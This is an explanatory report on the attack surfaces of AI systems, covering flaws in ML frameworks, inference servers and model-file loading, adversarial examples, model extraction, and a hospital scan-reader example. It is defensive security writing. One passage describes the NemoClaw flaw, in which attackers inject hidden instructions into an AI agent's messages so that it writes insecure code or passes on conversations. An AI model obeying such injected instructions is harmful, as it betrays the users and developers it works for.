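# Attack surfaces of AI systems: software vulnerabilities, unexpected behaviour, corner cases and IP leakage

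## Attack surfaces and the three layers of an AI system

The attack surface of an AI system is the set of points at which someone outside the system can feed something in, take something out or change how it works. For an ordinary program, those points are mostly network connections, files and login pages. An AI system has these too, and Herpig, in *Attack Surface of Machine Learning*, expects most conventional attacks to work against it. It also has further points of attack because part of its behaviour comes from data rather than code. Someone who can alter the data can change that behaviour, and someone who can ask the system enough questions can work out part of what is inside it.

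Four kinds of problem recur in AI systems. A *software vulnerability* is a flaw in code or configuration that lets someone break one of the system's security rules. *Unexpected behaviour* is an output or action that the designers did not intend, in response to the kind of input they built the system to handle. A *corner case* is a rare but permitted input, or combination of conditions, on which the system fails because training and testing hardly covered it. *Intellectual property (IP) leakage* is the loss of valuable confidential assets, such as the trained model, its design, the training data, source code, or the prompts a developer uses to instruct a language model.

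### A hospital and its scan reader

Take a hospital that sends its chest scans over a network to an AI service, which returns a list of suspected findings to the radiologist's screen. The hospital is invented but the type is common. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by the end of 2025, and radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorisations from 2023 to 2025. (They caution that authorisation is not adoption, so the figure is about what firms may sell.)

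The scanner saves each scan in DICOM, the usual format for medical images. *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes a DICOM file as a package that can hold patient identifiers, study details, timestamps, device identifiers and machine settings as well as the image. A central archive receives the files and sends them to the radiologists' workstations. In the example, the archive also sends a copy to the AI service.

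### How the model comes about

The model inside the service is a mathematical function, f(x; w). Here x is the scan, as a long list of pixel values, and w stands for the *weights*, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. To train the model, the vendor collects scans x₁ … xₙ for which radiologists have supplied the right answers y₁ … yₙ, the labels. It also picks a loss function L, which yields a large number for a bad answer and a small one for a good answer. Training is then a search for weights that make the average loss small:

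(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of scans and computes the error. It then computes how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. After many steps, the vendor tests the model on scans held back from training and ships the weights if the results are good enough. Running the model (*inference*) means computing f(x; w) for a new scan, normally with the weights fixed, although some systems keep learning in use.

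Nobody writes down a rule for what a tumour looks like. If the model misreads a scan, the cause may be millions of numbers that together gave the wrong result, rather than a faulty line of code. These numbers, the model's weights, are also stored in a file, and someone who copies it has the product without having paid for the data or the computing time.

An attacker can adapt the same procedure, as Nicolas Papernot, then at Google Brain, explained at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2019). Training calculates how the error changes with the weights. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, calculate how the error changes with the *input*, and nudge the pixels in the direction that increases the error. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose, often slightly, so that the model gets it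 wrong.

### Three layers

The *software stack* is the code and hardware drivers under the model: numerical libraries, frameworks for training and running models (such as PyTorch or TensorFlow), file parsers, the inference server that loads the model and answers requests, and the tools around them. For the hospital, it includes the parser that opens DICOM files and the code that turns the model's scores into a list of findings. The code that processes a model's scores is easy to overlook. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), they found that vulnerabilities often came from the way programmed logic combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate did not fix these errors.

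The *data layer* is everything the system learns from or reads. It includes the training scans, their labels and each new scan from the ward. If the vendor adds a language model to draft the written report, the data layer also includes the old reports and guidelines that the model looks up.

The *model layer* consists of the trained weights and the behaviour they encode.

All three layers exist both on the vendor's computers during training and in the service that the hospital uses. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) follows an AI system from data collection and labelling through preprocessing and model development to deployment and operation, with additional attack surface at each phase. An attack on the hospital may therefore begin long before the hospital buys the system. Herpig divides the attack surface by environment (training, deployment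 and the outside world) instead of by layer, and a later section compares such classifications.

### Attackers and what they are after

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines an *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. On the hospital's service, an attacker might enter through the network port that accepts scans, cause an effect through the tool radiologists use to correct labels, and extract data through the service's answers. The vendor can limit that last point but cannot close it, because the service exists to give answers.

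A point on the attack surface is not in itself a flaw. A port that accepts scans, for example, is there by design and becomes a problem only if there is a weakness behind it. NIST's *vulnerability* entry collects more than a dozen definitions from different publications, most of which describe a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that a threat could exploit or trigger. Several add that the weakness may be triggered accidentally. These definitions are much broader than "software vulnerability" as defined above, which requires a flaw in code or configuration and someone who can exploit it.

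Whether a weakness matters depends on the *threat model*, a statement of who might attack, with what access, and for what. Evtimov and colleagues describe the exercise as thinking through who would want to abuse the system, what capabilities they have, how they might go about it and how large the risk is. The most detailed vocabulary for the access part comes from Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these systems. For models that predict or classify, they distinguish attackers by what they can control:

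- part of the training data, with or without the power to set its labels
- the weights themselves
- the source code of the learning algorithm or of a library that it uses
- the inputs that the finished model receives
- nothing but queries, sent like any customer's, and the answers to them

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's architecture (its internal design). In a black-box attack, the attacker knows next to nothing and works through the ordinary interface. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and white-box attacks as useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. In the systems that Evtimov and colleagues explored, attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they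 knew every software component and all the model's parameters. The researchers conclude that a system should stop answering early when it receives several "wrong" inputs in a row.

The hospital faces several threat models. A rival company with a paid account can query the model but knows little about it, and wants the vendor's product. A labelling contractor with a grudge controls some training labels and may want the model to fail. A criminal who finds the image archive open to the internet can perhaps neither obtain the product nor make the model fail, but he can read patients' names.

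AI systems usually have three security goals. *Confidentiality* means that only people with permission learn the patients' data or the vendor's weights. *Integrity* means that nobody improperly changes the scans, labels or findings, or manipulates the model's answers for their own purposes. *Availability* means that the radiologist gets an answer in time. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), an overview from Japan's AI Safety Institute, maps eleven types of attack on AI onto these goals. Vassilev and colleagues use nearly the same scheme, but they use "privacy" instead of the traditional security term "confidentiality", and apply it to the theft of weights as well as the exposure of training data. For generative systems, which produce text or images, they add misuse as a fourth objective, which covers attacks that get around a developer's restrictions on harmful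 use.

One weakness can threaten several security goals at once. The security company Rapid7 points out that an imaging server exposed to the internet may leak names and dates of birth, which breaks confidentiality, and also endangers the integrity of the images, on which the diagnosis depends.

### Four ways for the service to fail

Suppose the vendor built the service on MONAI, an AI toolkit for medical imaging. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists public software flaws under CVE numbers. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-58757 Detail* (2025), a MONAI function deserialises entries in a data record whose names end in a certain suffix, with no security measures. Deserialising means rebuilding a program object from stored bytes, and in the format MONAI used here, this can run code. An attacker who got a doctored record into the service might therefore run their own program on the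 server. This is a software vulnerability, and an upgrade removes it. The NVD entry listed no known fixed version, but *CVE-2025-58757* (2025), from the security company Mend.io, gives version 1.5.1 as the fix.

Unexpected behaviour can occur even when the scan is ordinary and all the code works as intended. If most training scans from the intensive-care ward's portable machine showed pneumonia, the model may have learned to treat the machine's markings as a sign of the disease. It could then flag a healthy patient because a nurse used that machine for the scan.

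A few people have their heart on the right and their other organs mirrored to match. A scan of such a patient is valid but is a corner case, because a training set of thousands of scans may well contain none like it. The model's output is then unpredictable.

IP can leak without a break-in. A rival with a paid account can submit many scans, keep the answers and train its own model on them. Each request on its own looks like an ordinary customer's.

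The layers are places in the system and the four kinds of trouble are types of failure, so there is no reason for them to pair off, and they don't. Each kind can turn up in each layer:

| | Software vulnerability | Unexpected behaviour | Corner case | IP leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software stack** | The inference server obeys administrator commands from anyone on the network | An update changes how a library resizes images, and the model's scores drift | A scan with far more slices than usual, which the format allows, uses up the server's memory | An open code repository exposes the vendor's source code |
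| **Data layer** | A doctored data record runs code when the toolkit deserialises it | Training scans link one machine's markings with pneumonia, and healthy patients get a false alarm | No training scan shows mirrored organs, and the model misreads a patient who has them | A former employee keeps a copy of the labelled training scans |
| **Model layer** | A downloaded weights file runs code when the service loads it | The model that drafts reports adds a finding that no image shows | The model copes with a metal implant and with a tilted patient, but not with both at once | A rival trains a copy of the model on its answers |

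For most cells, the row marks the part that has the fault or the part that the vendor loses. The first column is looser. A software vulnerability is by definition a flaw in code or configuration, so strictly the whole column belongs to the software stack, and the lower two rows show what the attacker works through. MONAI provides real examples for both rows. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE lists a second flaw, *CVE-2025-58756* (2025), which involves saved models that users download from other platforms to save training time. Loading a malicious model can run code. The programming mistake, unsafe deserialisation, is the same as in the data record, but an engineer who inspected only the incoming data would miss it.

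Other cells are also debatable. One could attribute the failure on the mirrored patient to the training set, which lacks such scans, or to the model, which answers confidently without a basis for doing so.

### Failures that need no attacker

The failures in the two middle columns occur without any attack on the hospital. Papernot also used a medical example at the National Academies workshop, a model that classifies patients' records as diabetes, anorexia or healthy. It works as long as new records resemble the training records. For ambiguous records, the prediction may be wrong or have low confidence. Much of the range of possible inputs has not been modelled, and there the output can be random. These failures occur with honest patients, but a skilled adversary can also get a wrong answer from the model by slightly altering a record that looks legitimate.

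NIST's documents differ on whether to cover failures that involve no attacker. Several definitions of vulnerability in its glossary include weaknesses that someone triggers by accident, but the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues excludes design flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary. That exclusion is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks but awkward for whoever runs the service. Evtimov and colleagues observe that a defender who sees strange behaviour has trouble telling whether the model is under attack or has received input that is new but real.

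Unexpected behaviour and corner cases become part of the attack surface once someone knows which input triggers them and has a way to deliver it. Suppose a radiographer notices that a model overlooks nodules when a patient with an implant lies at an angle. At this point, it is a defect to report. But if the hospital also accepts scans from outside clinics through a web portal, a patient who has heard of the defect could have himself scanned in that position and obtain a clean result for his insurer. The threat model has changed even though the weights and code have not, because someone now has the knowledge, access and motive to exploit the defect.

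Such an attacker does not need the mathematics of adversarial examples. Evtimov and colleagues cite an attack in which Nassi and colleagues made an autonomous vehicle stop or veer out of its lane by projecting false images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markers onto and around a road. The attack worked without computing subtle changes to pixels because the designers had not anticipated projected images. Evtimov and colleagues add that retraining the model on such scenes often fixes the failure, until attackers find another scene the designers did not anticipate.

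One failure can also cause others. In the systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, models often acted on the outputs of other models. When an early model failed to stop an invalid input, later models processed data outside their valid range, and the models and code after them behaved in undefined ways. Even inputs that were merely unusual caused odd behaviour that exposed information about the system, which helps an attacker search for more harmful inputs.

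## Software vulnerabilities in the code that trains and runs models

When the hospital's AI service fails, the vendor needs to know whether to repair the code or the model. The fault is in the code if correcting a line or a setting removes it without changing the weights, as is the case for every software vulnerability. If the model links one machine's markings with pneumonia, the fault is in the model, because no edit to the program would remove that link from the weights.

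Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer, installs its own updates on Windows. According to Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* (2026), the updater calls a function meant to check that each update carries a valid signature, but the function does nothing, so the computer runs whatever the updater downloads. An attacker would still have to control the reply that Ollama receives when it looks for updates, for instance by breaking into the update server. The macOS version checks signatures properly, and doing the same on Windows would fix the flaw without changing any model.

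Memory errors, endless loops and missing authentication are recurring flaws in AI software. Programs keep their data in blocks of memory called buffers. Much of the fast code in AI systems is in C or C++, which do not automatically stop a program from going past the end of a buffer. In an *out-of-bounds write*, the program overwrites whatever lies beyond the buffer. Often this only causes a crash, but if the overwritten bytes determine which instruction runs next, an attacker who controls what is written can take over the program. An *out-of-bounds read* copies data from beyond the buffer, which may include passwords. A *use-after-free* error occurs when a program keeps using a buffer it has freed, or released, even though that memory may now hold something else. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) describes one in llama.cpp, an engine for running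 language models. The server could rerun a stored computation after a client had freed the buffers that the computation used and filled the same memory with other data.

An endless loop never meets its stopping condition. The program keeps running but stops responding, and a single bad request can block the service for every other user. Missing authentication means that a server carries out commands without checking who sent them. Developers often leave authentication out deliberately because they assume that only the computer's owner can reach the program, and later someone connects it to a network.

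### Three frameworks in 2017

In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) examined the code of three frameworks at a time when most security research on deep learning concerned the models. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines of code and used 97 Python modules. Torch, the forerunner of PyTorch, had 590,000 lines and used 48 Lua modules. Caffe had only 127,000 lines but depended on 137 other libraries. A developer can write a digit recogniser on top of such a framework in a few dozen lines without looking at the code of the framework or its dependencies.

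The researchers found dozens of flaws, and 15 of them received CVE numbers. All 15 were in packages that the frameworks depended on, including 11 in the image library OpenCV, which both Caffe and Torch used. Twelve could crash or stall an application. The other three were overflows, a type of error that can also let an attacker take control.

Xiao and colleagues describe three ways to reach such flaws, using the example of a program that recognises handwritten digits. First, an attacker can send the program a malformed image. Second, an attacker who supplies training data can pollute or mislabel the samples. This can do harm without any software flaw, but a flaw can hide the tampering. The researchers noticed that frameworks and ordinary image viewers sometimes parsed the same file differently, so a person checking the training images might see one picture while the framework read another.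 Third, an attacker can offer a malformed model for others to download, and a flaw in the code that reads model files can help conceal the manipulation. The paper describes only the attacks through malformed inputs in detail.

One of these attacks uses an endless loop in numpy, a library for calculating with arrays of numbers. Its padding function adds values to the ends of an array to reach a required length. A loop adds them in portions for as long as the number of values still missing exceeds a limit calculated from the array. For an empty array, this limit is negative, so the number still missing always exceeds it and the loop never ends. Xiao and colleagues used a specially made sound file to trigger this fault, which hung a sample TensorFlow application that classifies city noises. Checking for empty arrays before the loop removes the fault.

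The overflow in OpenCV also came from a number that the program did not check. A BMP image can contain a palette, a list of colours with four bytes for each. OpenCV reserved space for 256 colours, which is 1,024 bytes, but copied as many colours as the image file specified. A file that specified 10,000 colours would make it copy 40,000 bytes into the 1,024-byte buffer. The researchers used an image of this kind to make a sample Caffe classifier open a remote shell, a command line through which they could control the computer. The hospital's DICOM parser could be vulnerable in the same way, since it also reads sizes and counts from files that come from elsewhere.

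A memory error can also change a classification. In another part of OpenCV's BMP decoder, a malformed image could cause the program to write pixel data outside the image's buffer. If the application stores its result at that address, the pixel data can overwrite "suspicious" with "healthy". An attacker who takes over the flow of the program could instead make it skip the model. Xiao and colleagues present both as possibilities and do not report having falsified a classification this way. An attacker with a remote shell on the classifier's computer could presumably falsify one more easily.

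The result would look like the effect of an adversarial example, but the attacker needs to know nothing about the weights. The attack would work equally well against a model that never made a mistake, so retraining would not help. OpenCV's developers fixed the decoder by checking the image's width, height and number of pixels against fixed limits before decoding.

Xiao and colleagues considered whether a closed system is safe, for example a camera that runs its own recognition model and accepts no files. They judged the risk lower but not zero, because an attacker might tamper with the sensor. If the camera sends its pictures to a server, an attacker might also work out how the two communicate and send malformed data to the server directly.

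### Why fuzzing misses some faults

The researchers found the flaws largely by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. In the most common variety, coverage-guided fuzzing, the fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps any input that reaches a new part, and alters it further. This works well on a file parser, where, for example, compressed and uncompressed images trigger different branches of the code.

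Coverage-guided fuzzing works much less well on a neural network. In the digit recogniser, nearly every image goes through the same layers of multiplication and addition. After the first image, the fuzzer records hardly any new code, so its record doesn't show which images bring the program closer to an error. Xiao and colleagues concluded that coverage-guided fuzzers would have trouble finding even a simple division by zero when a model runs.

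*On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a division-by-zero error in the framework Keras. One Keras layer calculates how widely a set of values is spread, and the developers rewrote the calculation to avoid dividing by zero. The spread is zero when all the values are equal, but the program runs the same lines of code whether or not they are equal.

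### Counting vulnerabilities by keyword

Lai and colleagues studied what kinds of vulnerability developers had repaired in TensorFlow, PyTorch, Keras, Caffe and OpenCV. They compiled search terms such as "overflow", "crash", "malicious" and "race", tested them on TensorFlow's published security advisories, and revised the terms to catch advisories the search had missed. They then searched the projects' change records up to 10 January 2023, keeping only proposed changes that the developers had accepted. Two of the researchers read and independently labelled each match, deciding among other things whether it was a vulnerability and what had caused it. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They identified 3,049 vulnerabilities among more than 10,000 candidate records.

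| Project | Vulnerabilities counted by Lai and colleagues | Entries in the National Vulnerability Database |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 2,154 | 407 |
| OpenCV | 563 | 35 |
| PyTorch | 217 | 1 |
| Caffe | 70 | 0 |
| Keras | 45 | 0 |

The search terms probably fit the language of TensorFlow's developers best, because the researchers tuned them on TensorFlow's security advisories, and none of the other four projects maintained its own. The results therefore do not show that TensorFlow is ten times as dangerous as PyTorch. The search had a precision of 99.03% on the advisories, but its accuracy on GitHub records in general was 82.39%. Reading the matches by hand removes false alarms but does not recover repairs described in words missing from the list of search terms. A search of past repairs also cannot reveal flaws that nobody has found.

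The count also uses a broad definition of vulnerability. One of the paper's examples is a PyTorch crash on computers whose graphics processors differ in power, which is a real defect, but it is hard to see how an outsider would exploit it. So 3,049 is best understood as the number of repairs that two careful readers thought were relevant to security, rather than an estimate of how many ways there are to break in.

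The largest group by cause, with 950 cases, involved poor control of memory and other resources. Among the vulnerabilities that Lai and colleagues considered specific to deep learning, almost 97% were caused by missing checks on an algorithm's settings or on *tensors*, the multidimensional arrays of numbers these frameworks operate on. For example, a program might expect a two-dimensional tensor but never check that it has received one. A fuzzer that varies only the pictures, not the tensor shapes or settings, would not find such faults.

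### Two searches from 2026

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, built a fuzzer that varies the shapes and settings. Frameworks assemble neural networks from standard operations, or operators, and run most of the arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs). One common operator, convolution, slides a small filter across an image. The height of its output follows from the settings:

H_out = (H_in + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) / S + 1

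Here H_in is the height of the input, P the padding at each edge, K the height of the filter, D the spacing between the filter's cells, and S the distance the filter moves at each step. An input 128 rows high, with P = 1, K = 5, D = 1 and S = 1, gives an output of 126 rows. Two of the researchers spent about a month extracting 45 such rules for 13 operators from the documentation. A constraint solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of equations and conditions, then produces valid settings. After each solution, GPU-Fuzz forbids a value it has just used, which pushes the solver towards untried combinations. GPU-Fuzz runs each combination in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle while a tool from NVIDIA checks the program's memory accesses.

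This method uncovered 13 new bugs, seven of them in PyTorch. In one of the PyTorch bugs, the fuzzer had chosen an extreme but permitted step of 200 in each direction. PyTorch calculated the number of elements to process as a 64-bit integer and then stored it as a 32-bit integer, which cannot hold values above about 2.1 billion. The number was too large and lost its upper digits. PyTorch used what remained to divide up the work on the GPU, and the GPU wrote outside its buffer, but the user saw no error message. Seven of the 13 bugs were faulty memory accesses, and five of those corrupted memory silently.

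In five four-hour runs on PyTorch, GPU-Fuzz found an average of 26 memory errors per run, while NNSmith, an older tool that generates whole networks, found none. NNSmith found 293 cases of inconsistent numerical results, which GPU-Fuzz cannot detect. These averages probably include repeats of the same bug, since the whole project found only 13 new bugs. GPU-Fuzz covers 13 operators out of hundreds.

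Li and colleagues describe the memory errors as severe security vulnerabilities but do not demonstrate an attack. Whether one is possible depends on who controls the settings. In the hospital's service, the vendor chooses the settings, and a patient's scan cannot change the filter's step. A cloud company that runs its customers' own models is more exposed, because any customer can choose the settings.

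Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Rise From The Ashes*, searched PyTorch's code for vulnerabilities without running it. Their tool, PHOENIX, uses a language model (GPT-5.4) to summarise 40 earlier PyTorch fixes and 16 general rules about dangerous programming mistakes. For each summary, it retrieves related PyTorch code and looks for places where one part relies on a condition that another part has not ensured. Such gaps are common in frameworks because users call Python code, while the arithmetic is done in C++ or CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPUs, and a check may be missing from both parts because each relies on the other to make it.

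One of the bugs was a missing pair of brackets in PyTorch's formula for how many channels fit into a block of memory shared by several processes. PyTorch should have divided the block's size by the product of four bytes and the number of processes, but it divided by four and then multiplied by the number of processes. For a 4,096-byte block and eight processes, this gives 8,192 channels instead of 128, so the safety check would accept channel numbers far beyond the end of the block. A fuzzer could find this bug only on a computer set up for several processes with shared GPU memory.

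PHOENIX raised 36 alarms. Yang and colleagues judged 31 of them to be real bugs and reported them. PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 and accepted 20 of the researchers' patches. If the five unconfirmed reports were all wrong, the share of false alarms would rise from 14% to 28%, still far lower than for the two general-purpose analysers in the comparison. Bandit raised 172 alarms and found one real bug, while the Clang Static Analyzer raised 218 and found none. Some of the 31 bugs, such as inefficient algorithms and faulty diagnostic information, are not vulnerabilities.

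Two fuzzers that also use language models found 20 distinct bugs in PyTorch, only one of which was among the 31 that PHOENIX found. Some of this difference is expected, because the methods look for somewhat different things. But the overlap would surely have been larger if either PHOENIX or the two fuzzers had found nearly all the bugs in PyTorch.

Another bug PHOENIX found complicates the test for a software fault. A PyTorch operator used during training left out one dimension when calculating a memory address, so it could silently read the error signals of the wrong samples. Correcting the formula fixes the program, but a model already trained with the faulty version keeps the resulting weights until someone retrains it.

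### Servers and tools around the model

An attacker usually has to get a particular file or setting into the system to exploit a framework bug, but an inference server accepts requests from the network. The engine llama.cpp has an optional RPC server that spreads one model's work over several machines. In November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck disclosed a flaw in this server, CVE-2026-137567. The server normally checks that data it copies will fit the destination, but it skips this check if a client names a destination tensor with no elements, and can then write to memory outside the buffer. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), which reprints the National Vulnerability Database's description, lists a crash or the execution of an attacker's code as possible results.

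*Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the RPC server has no built-in authentication, so anyone who can reach its network port can send such a request. Nobody had reported an attack by the end of November. The flaw affects only computers that run the RPC server. The maintainers had already called this component "fragile and insecure" in their documentation and advised against using it on open networks. Build b12658 adds the missing check but not authentication, so operators still have to keep the port closed to untrusted users.

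MITRE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) describes an earlier flaw of the same kind in this component, in which the server skipped its bounds checks when a tensor's buffer field was zero. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026), the developers' fix only made the server reject an empty buffer in one function and left other fields unchecked. A user reported the remaining problem, but GitHub closed the report automatically because nobody had responded. OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) describes another flaw, in llama.cpp's main server, which accepted a negative value for one setting without checking it and could then write out of bounds.

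These flaws closely resemble the numpy bug from 2017. The format allows a value of zero, an empty array or a negative number, but the programmer did not anticipate it. Faisal reports a second llama.cpp flaw from the same month, similar to the earlier one that made the sound classifier hang. Anyone who can reach the main server can exploit it to hang the server and exhaust its memory.

Ollama had a serious memory error, CVE-2026-7482, in the code that converts a model file to a more compact form. The file states the size of each tensor, and Ollama did not check this figure against the file's actual length. If the stated size was too large, Ollama read past the end of the buffer and copied the data there into the new model, which the attacker could then have the server send to another address. Ollama's interface has no authentication by default. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability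 Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) reports that the leaked data could include access keys, system prompts and other users' conversations, and that the error probably affected more than 300,000 servers.

This Ollama flaw had no CVE number for months, so any count of CVE entries would have missed it. @IT's *「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」Ollamaの脆弱性が危ない“3つの理由” 30万台に影響か* (2026) reports that Ollama's developers fixed the flaw fairly quickly but did not mark the release as a security update, and that MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, did not answer the finders' request for a number. Another organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers eventually assigned one.

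### What attackers wanted

Attackers have exploited flaws in three other AI tools, Langflow, MLflow and Ray. Langflow is a visual tool for assembling applications from language models. One of its functions is meant to check whether Python code is valid, but vulnerable versions also ran the code, without isolating it from the rest of the computer. In *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets*, Cashdollar (2026) reports that researchers at the internet company Akamai saw attackers use this flaw, CVE-2025-3248, to install a program that floods other computers with traffic on command. The program did not mine cryptocurrency, search for further machines or survive a restart. Any powerful server would have suited the attackers, but Cashdollar explains that AI servers tend to have plenty of computing power and bandwidth, and that development teams often set up experimental tools without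 the usual network protection.

Attackers have exploited a flaw in MLflow, a platform for managing models from training to use, to collect credentials. MLflow can send an automatic message to a web address when a certain event occurs, and it lets users test the address first. The test required no login. MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) explains that MLflow checked only the original address and then followed any redirect to another. An outsider could therefore make the server fetch a page from inside the company's network and return the contents. On rented cloud computers, one such page supplies the machine's own access credentials. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* cites the security firm watchTowr, which saw attackers collecting cloud credentials and other secrets within hours of the CVE number being assigned. Version 3.15.0 corrects the flaw. An earlier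 version had introduced a protection against this type of attack, but the attackers got around it.

Ray distributes Python programs and machine-learning jobs over many computers. When a developer runs it on a laptop, a malicious website can reach it through the developer's browser using an attack called DNS rebinding. The website first gives the browser its real network address, then replaces it with the address of the visitor's own computer. The browser still treats both as the same site and lets the site's code talk to Ray. Ray's defence was to check for "Mozilla" at the start of the label that browsers send with each request, but attackers can get around this in Firefox and Safari. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports that the flaw, CVE-2025-62593, lets an attacker run code on the developer's machine, and that Ray 2.52.0 fixes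 it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has said that attackers are exploiting it. What they have used it for is not publicly known, unlike in the attacks on Langflow and MLflow.

None of these reports mentions an attacker taking a model, but three cases are a small sample and may not be typical. Victims notice a traffic flood at once, and they tend to discover that credentials were stolen when someone uses them. A thief who copies a file of weights and doesn't reveal it may leave little evidence to report.

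LiteLLM is a gateway that connects a company's applications to language models from many providers, and it stores the access keys for all of them. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* describes two flaws that the security firm Check Point found in it. One let users with minimal rights reach administrator functions, and the other could let an attacker make the gateway send a provider's key to a server of their choice. A thief with such a key can use the models at the victim's expense but does not obtain the models themselves.

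A software flaw can also give an attacker control over how a model behaves. SC Media's *Nvidia NemoClaw vulnerability allows full control of AI agent's local model server* describes a flaw that researchers at Oasis Security found in NemoClaw, an NVIDIA tool for AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own). If a developer visited a malicious website, the site could use DNS rebinding to reach the Ollama server that ran the agent's model. The attacker could then add hidden instructions to every message the agent sent to the model, making it write insecure code or pass on conversations. The agent would behave as if someone had tampered with the model's training, even though the attack didn't require any change to the model's weights.

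## Model files and settings that run code

Suppose the hospital's vendor wants a language model to draft radiology reports and downloads a finished one instead of training its own. A common source is the Hugging Face Hub, a website where anyone with a free account can publish a model. Loading the download can run code that the publisher wrote, even though it looks like data (a very long list of numbers, called weights, and some settings). The code has the same access to files and passwords as the engineer who loaded the model. It can run before the model drafts any reports, and even if nothing is wrong with the weights.

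### How loading a model can run code

A model on the Hub is a folder of files. One or more of them hold the weights. A settings file, usually config.json, gives the type of model, the number of layers, the size of the vocabulary and so on. Some folders also contain Python code, for designs that the standard libraries lack. Many developers load these folders with Transformers, Hugging Face's own library, which does roughly the following:

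1. It downloads the settings file and turns it into an object in memory.
2. It finds the Python class that defines this type of model and builds the layers according to the settings.
3. It reads the weights file and copies the numbers into the layers.
4. It returns the finished model to the developer's program.

The best-known danger is in the weights file. Python programs have long saved objects with a module called pickle, and PyTorch's file format contains pickle files. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explain that pickle saves an object by writing a small program that rebuilds it, which Python runs when someone loads the file. For an array of weights, the program calls a function that creates an array, but it can also call one that deletes files or connects to another computer.

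*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) notes that Python's documentation warns against loading pickle files from untrusted sources. Pickle is working as documented when a malicious file runs code, so the software vulnerability is in the program that loads the untrusted file.

Transformers runs Python code in the model's folder only if the developer sets trust_remote_code to True, and the default is False. Settings files are a less obvious risk. A setting can name the class or function that builds part of the model, which is safe if the library accepts only names from a fixed list. If the library looks up any name it finds, whoever wrote the settings file chooses which code runs.

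### What weights-only formats leave open

Weights files in Hugging Face's safetensors format contain no program to execute. They hold only the weights and one block of metadata in JSON, a text format for values such as words, numbers and lists. PyTorch now loads only weights by default, and lets a pickle file call only the functions on a fixed list.

But a weights file is only part of a model. Digregorio and colleagues argue that weights-only formats shift trust to whoever supplies the architecture, any custom layers, the code that prepares the inputs and the supporting libraries. The program that reads the file can also have ordinary bugs, like the memory error in Ollama. The weights may also contain a backdoor, which no file format can rule out because a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers.

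### CVE-2026-4372 in Transformers

Companies have written the trust_remote_code default into their security policies, and automated scanners search for code that changes it. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains how a model could run its publisher's code even with the option left at its default of False.

When Transformers read config.json, it copied every field into its settings object, including fields that its developers meant only for internal use. One internal field selected the implementation of attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate parts of a text to each other. The implementation could be a *kernel*, a package of optimised code on the Hub. If the field contained a kernel's address, Transformers downloaded and imported the kernel, and importing a Python package runs code in it.

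An attacker therefore had to publish a malicious package and a model whose settings pointed to it. The weights could be genuine and in safetensors format. The option that users trusted made no difference, because it controlled the Python files that came with a model and the kernel loader never checked it. Hugging Face's developers had seen part of the danger. Transformers deleted the internal version of the field when it wrote a settings file, but when it read one, it overwrote only the public version.

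Pluto Security says the flaw affects versions 4.56.0, released on 29 August 2025, through 5.2.x, and only on computers with the optional kernels package. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto's narrower range is more convincing because the company identified the change that introduced the vulnerable code. Pluto reported the flaw on 23 February 2026, and Hugging Face released the fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March.

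The new version refuses to copy the dangerous internal fields. Pluto Security has doubts about this change, because a list of forbidden fields works only if it includes every dangerous one. It would prefer a list of permitted fields. The new version also loads kernels from outside Hugging Face's official collection only if the developer sets trust_remote_code to True, which Pluto Security considers a sound change.

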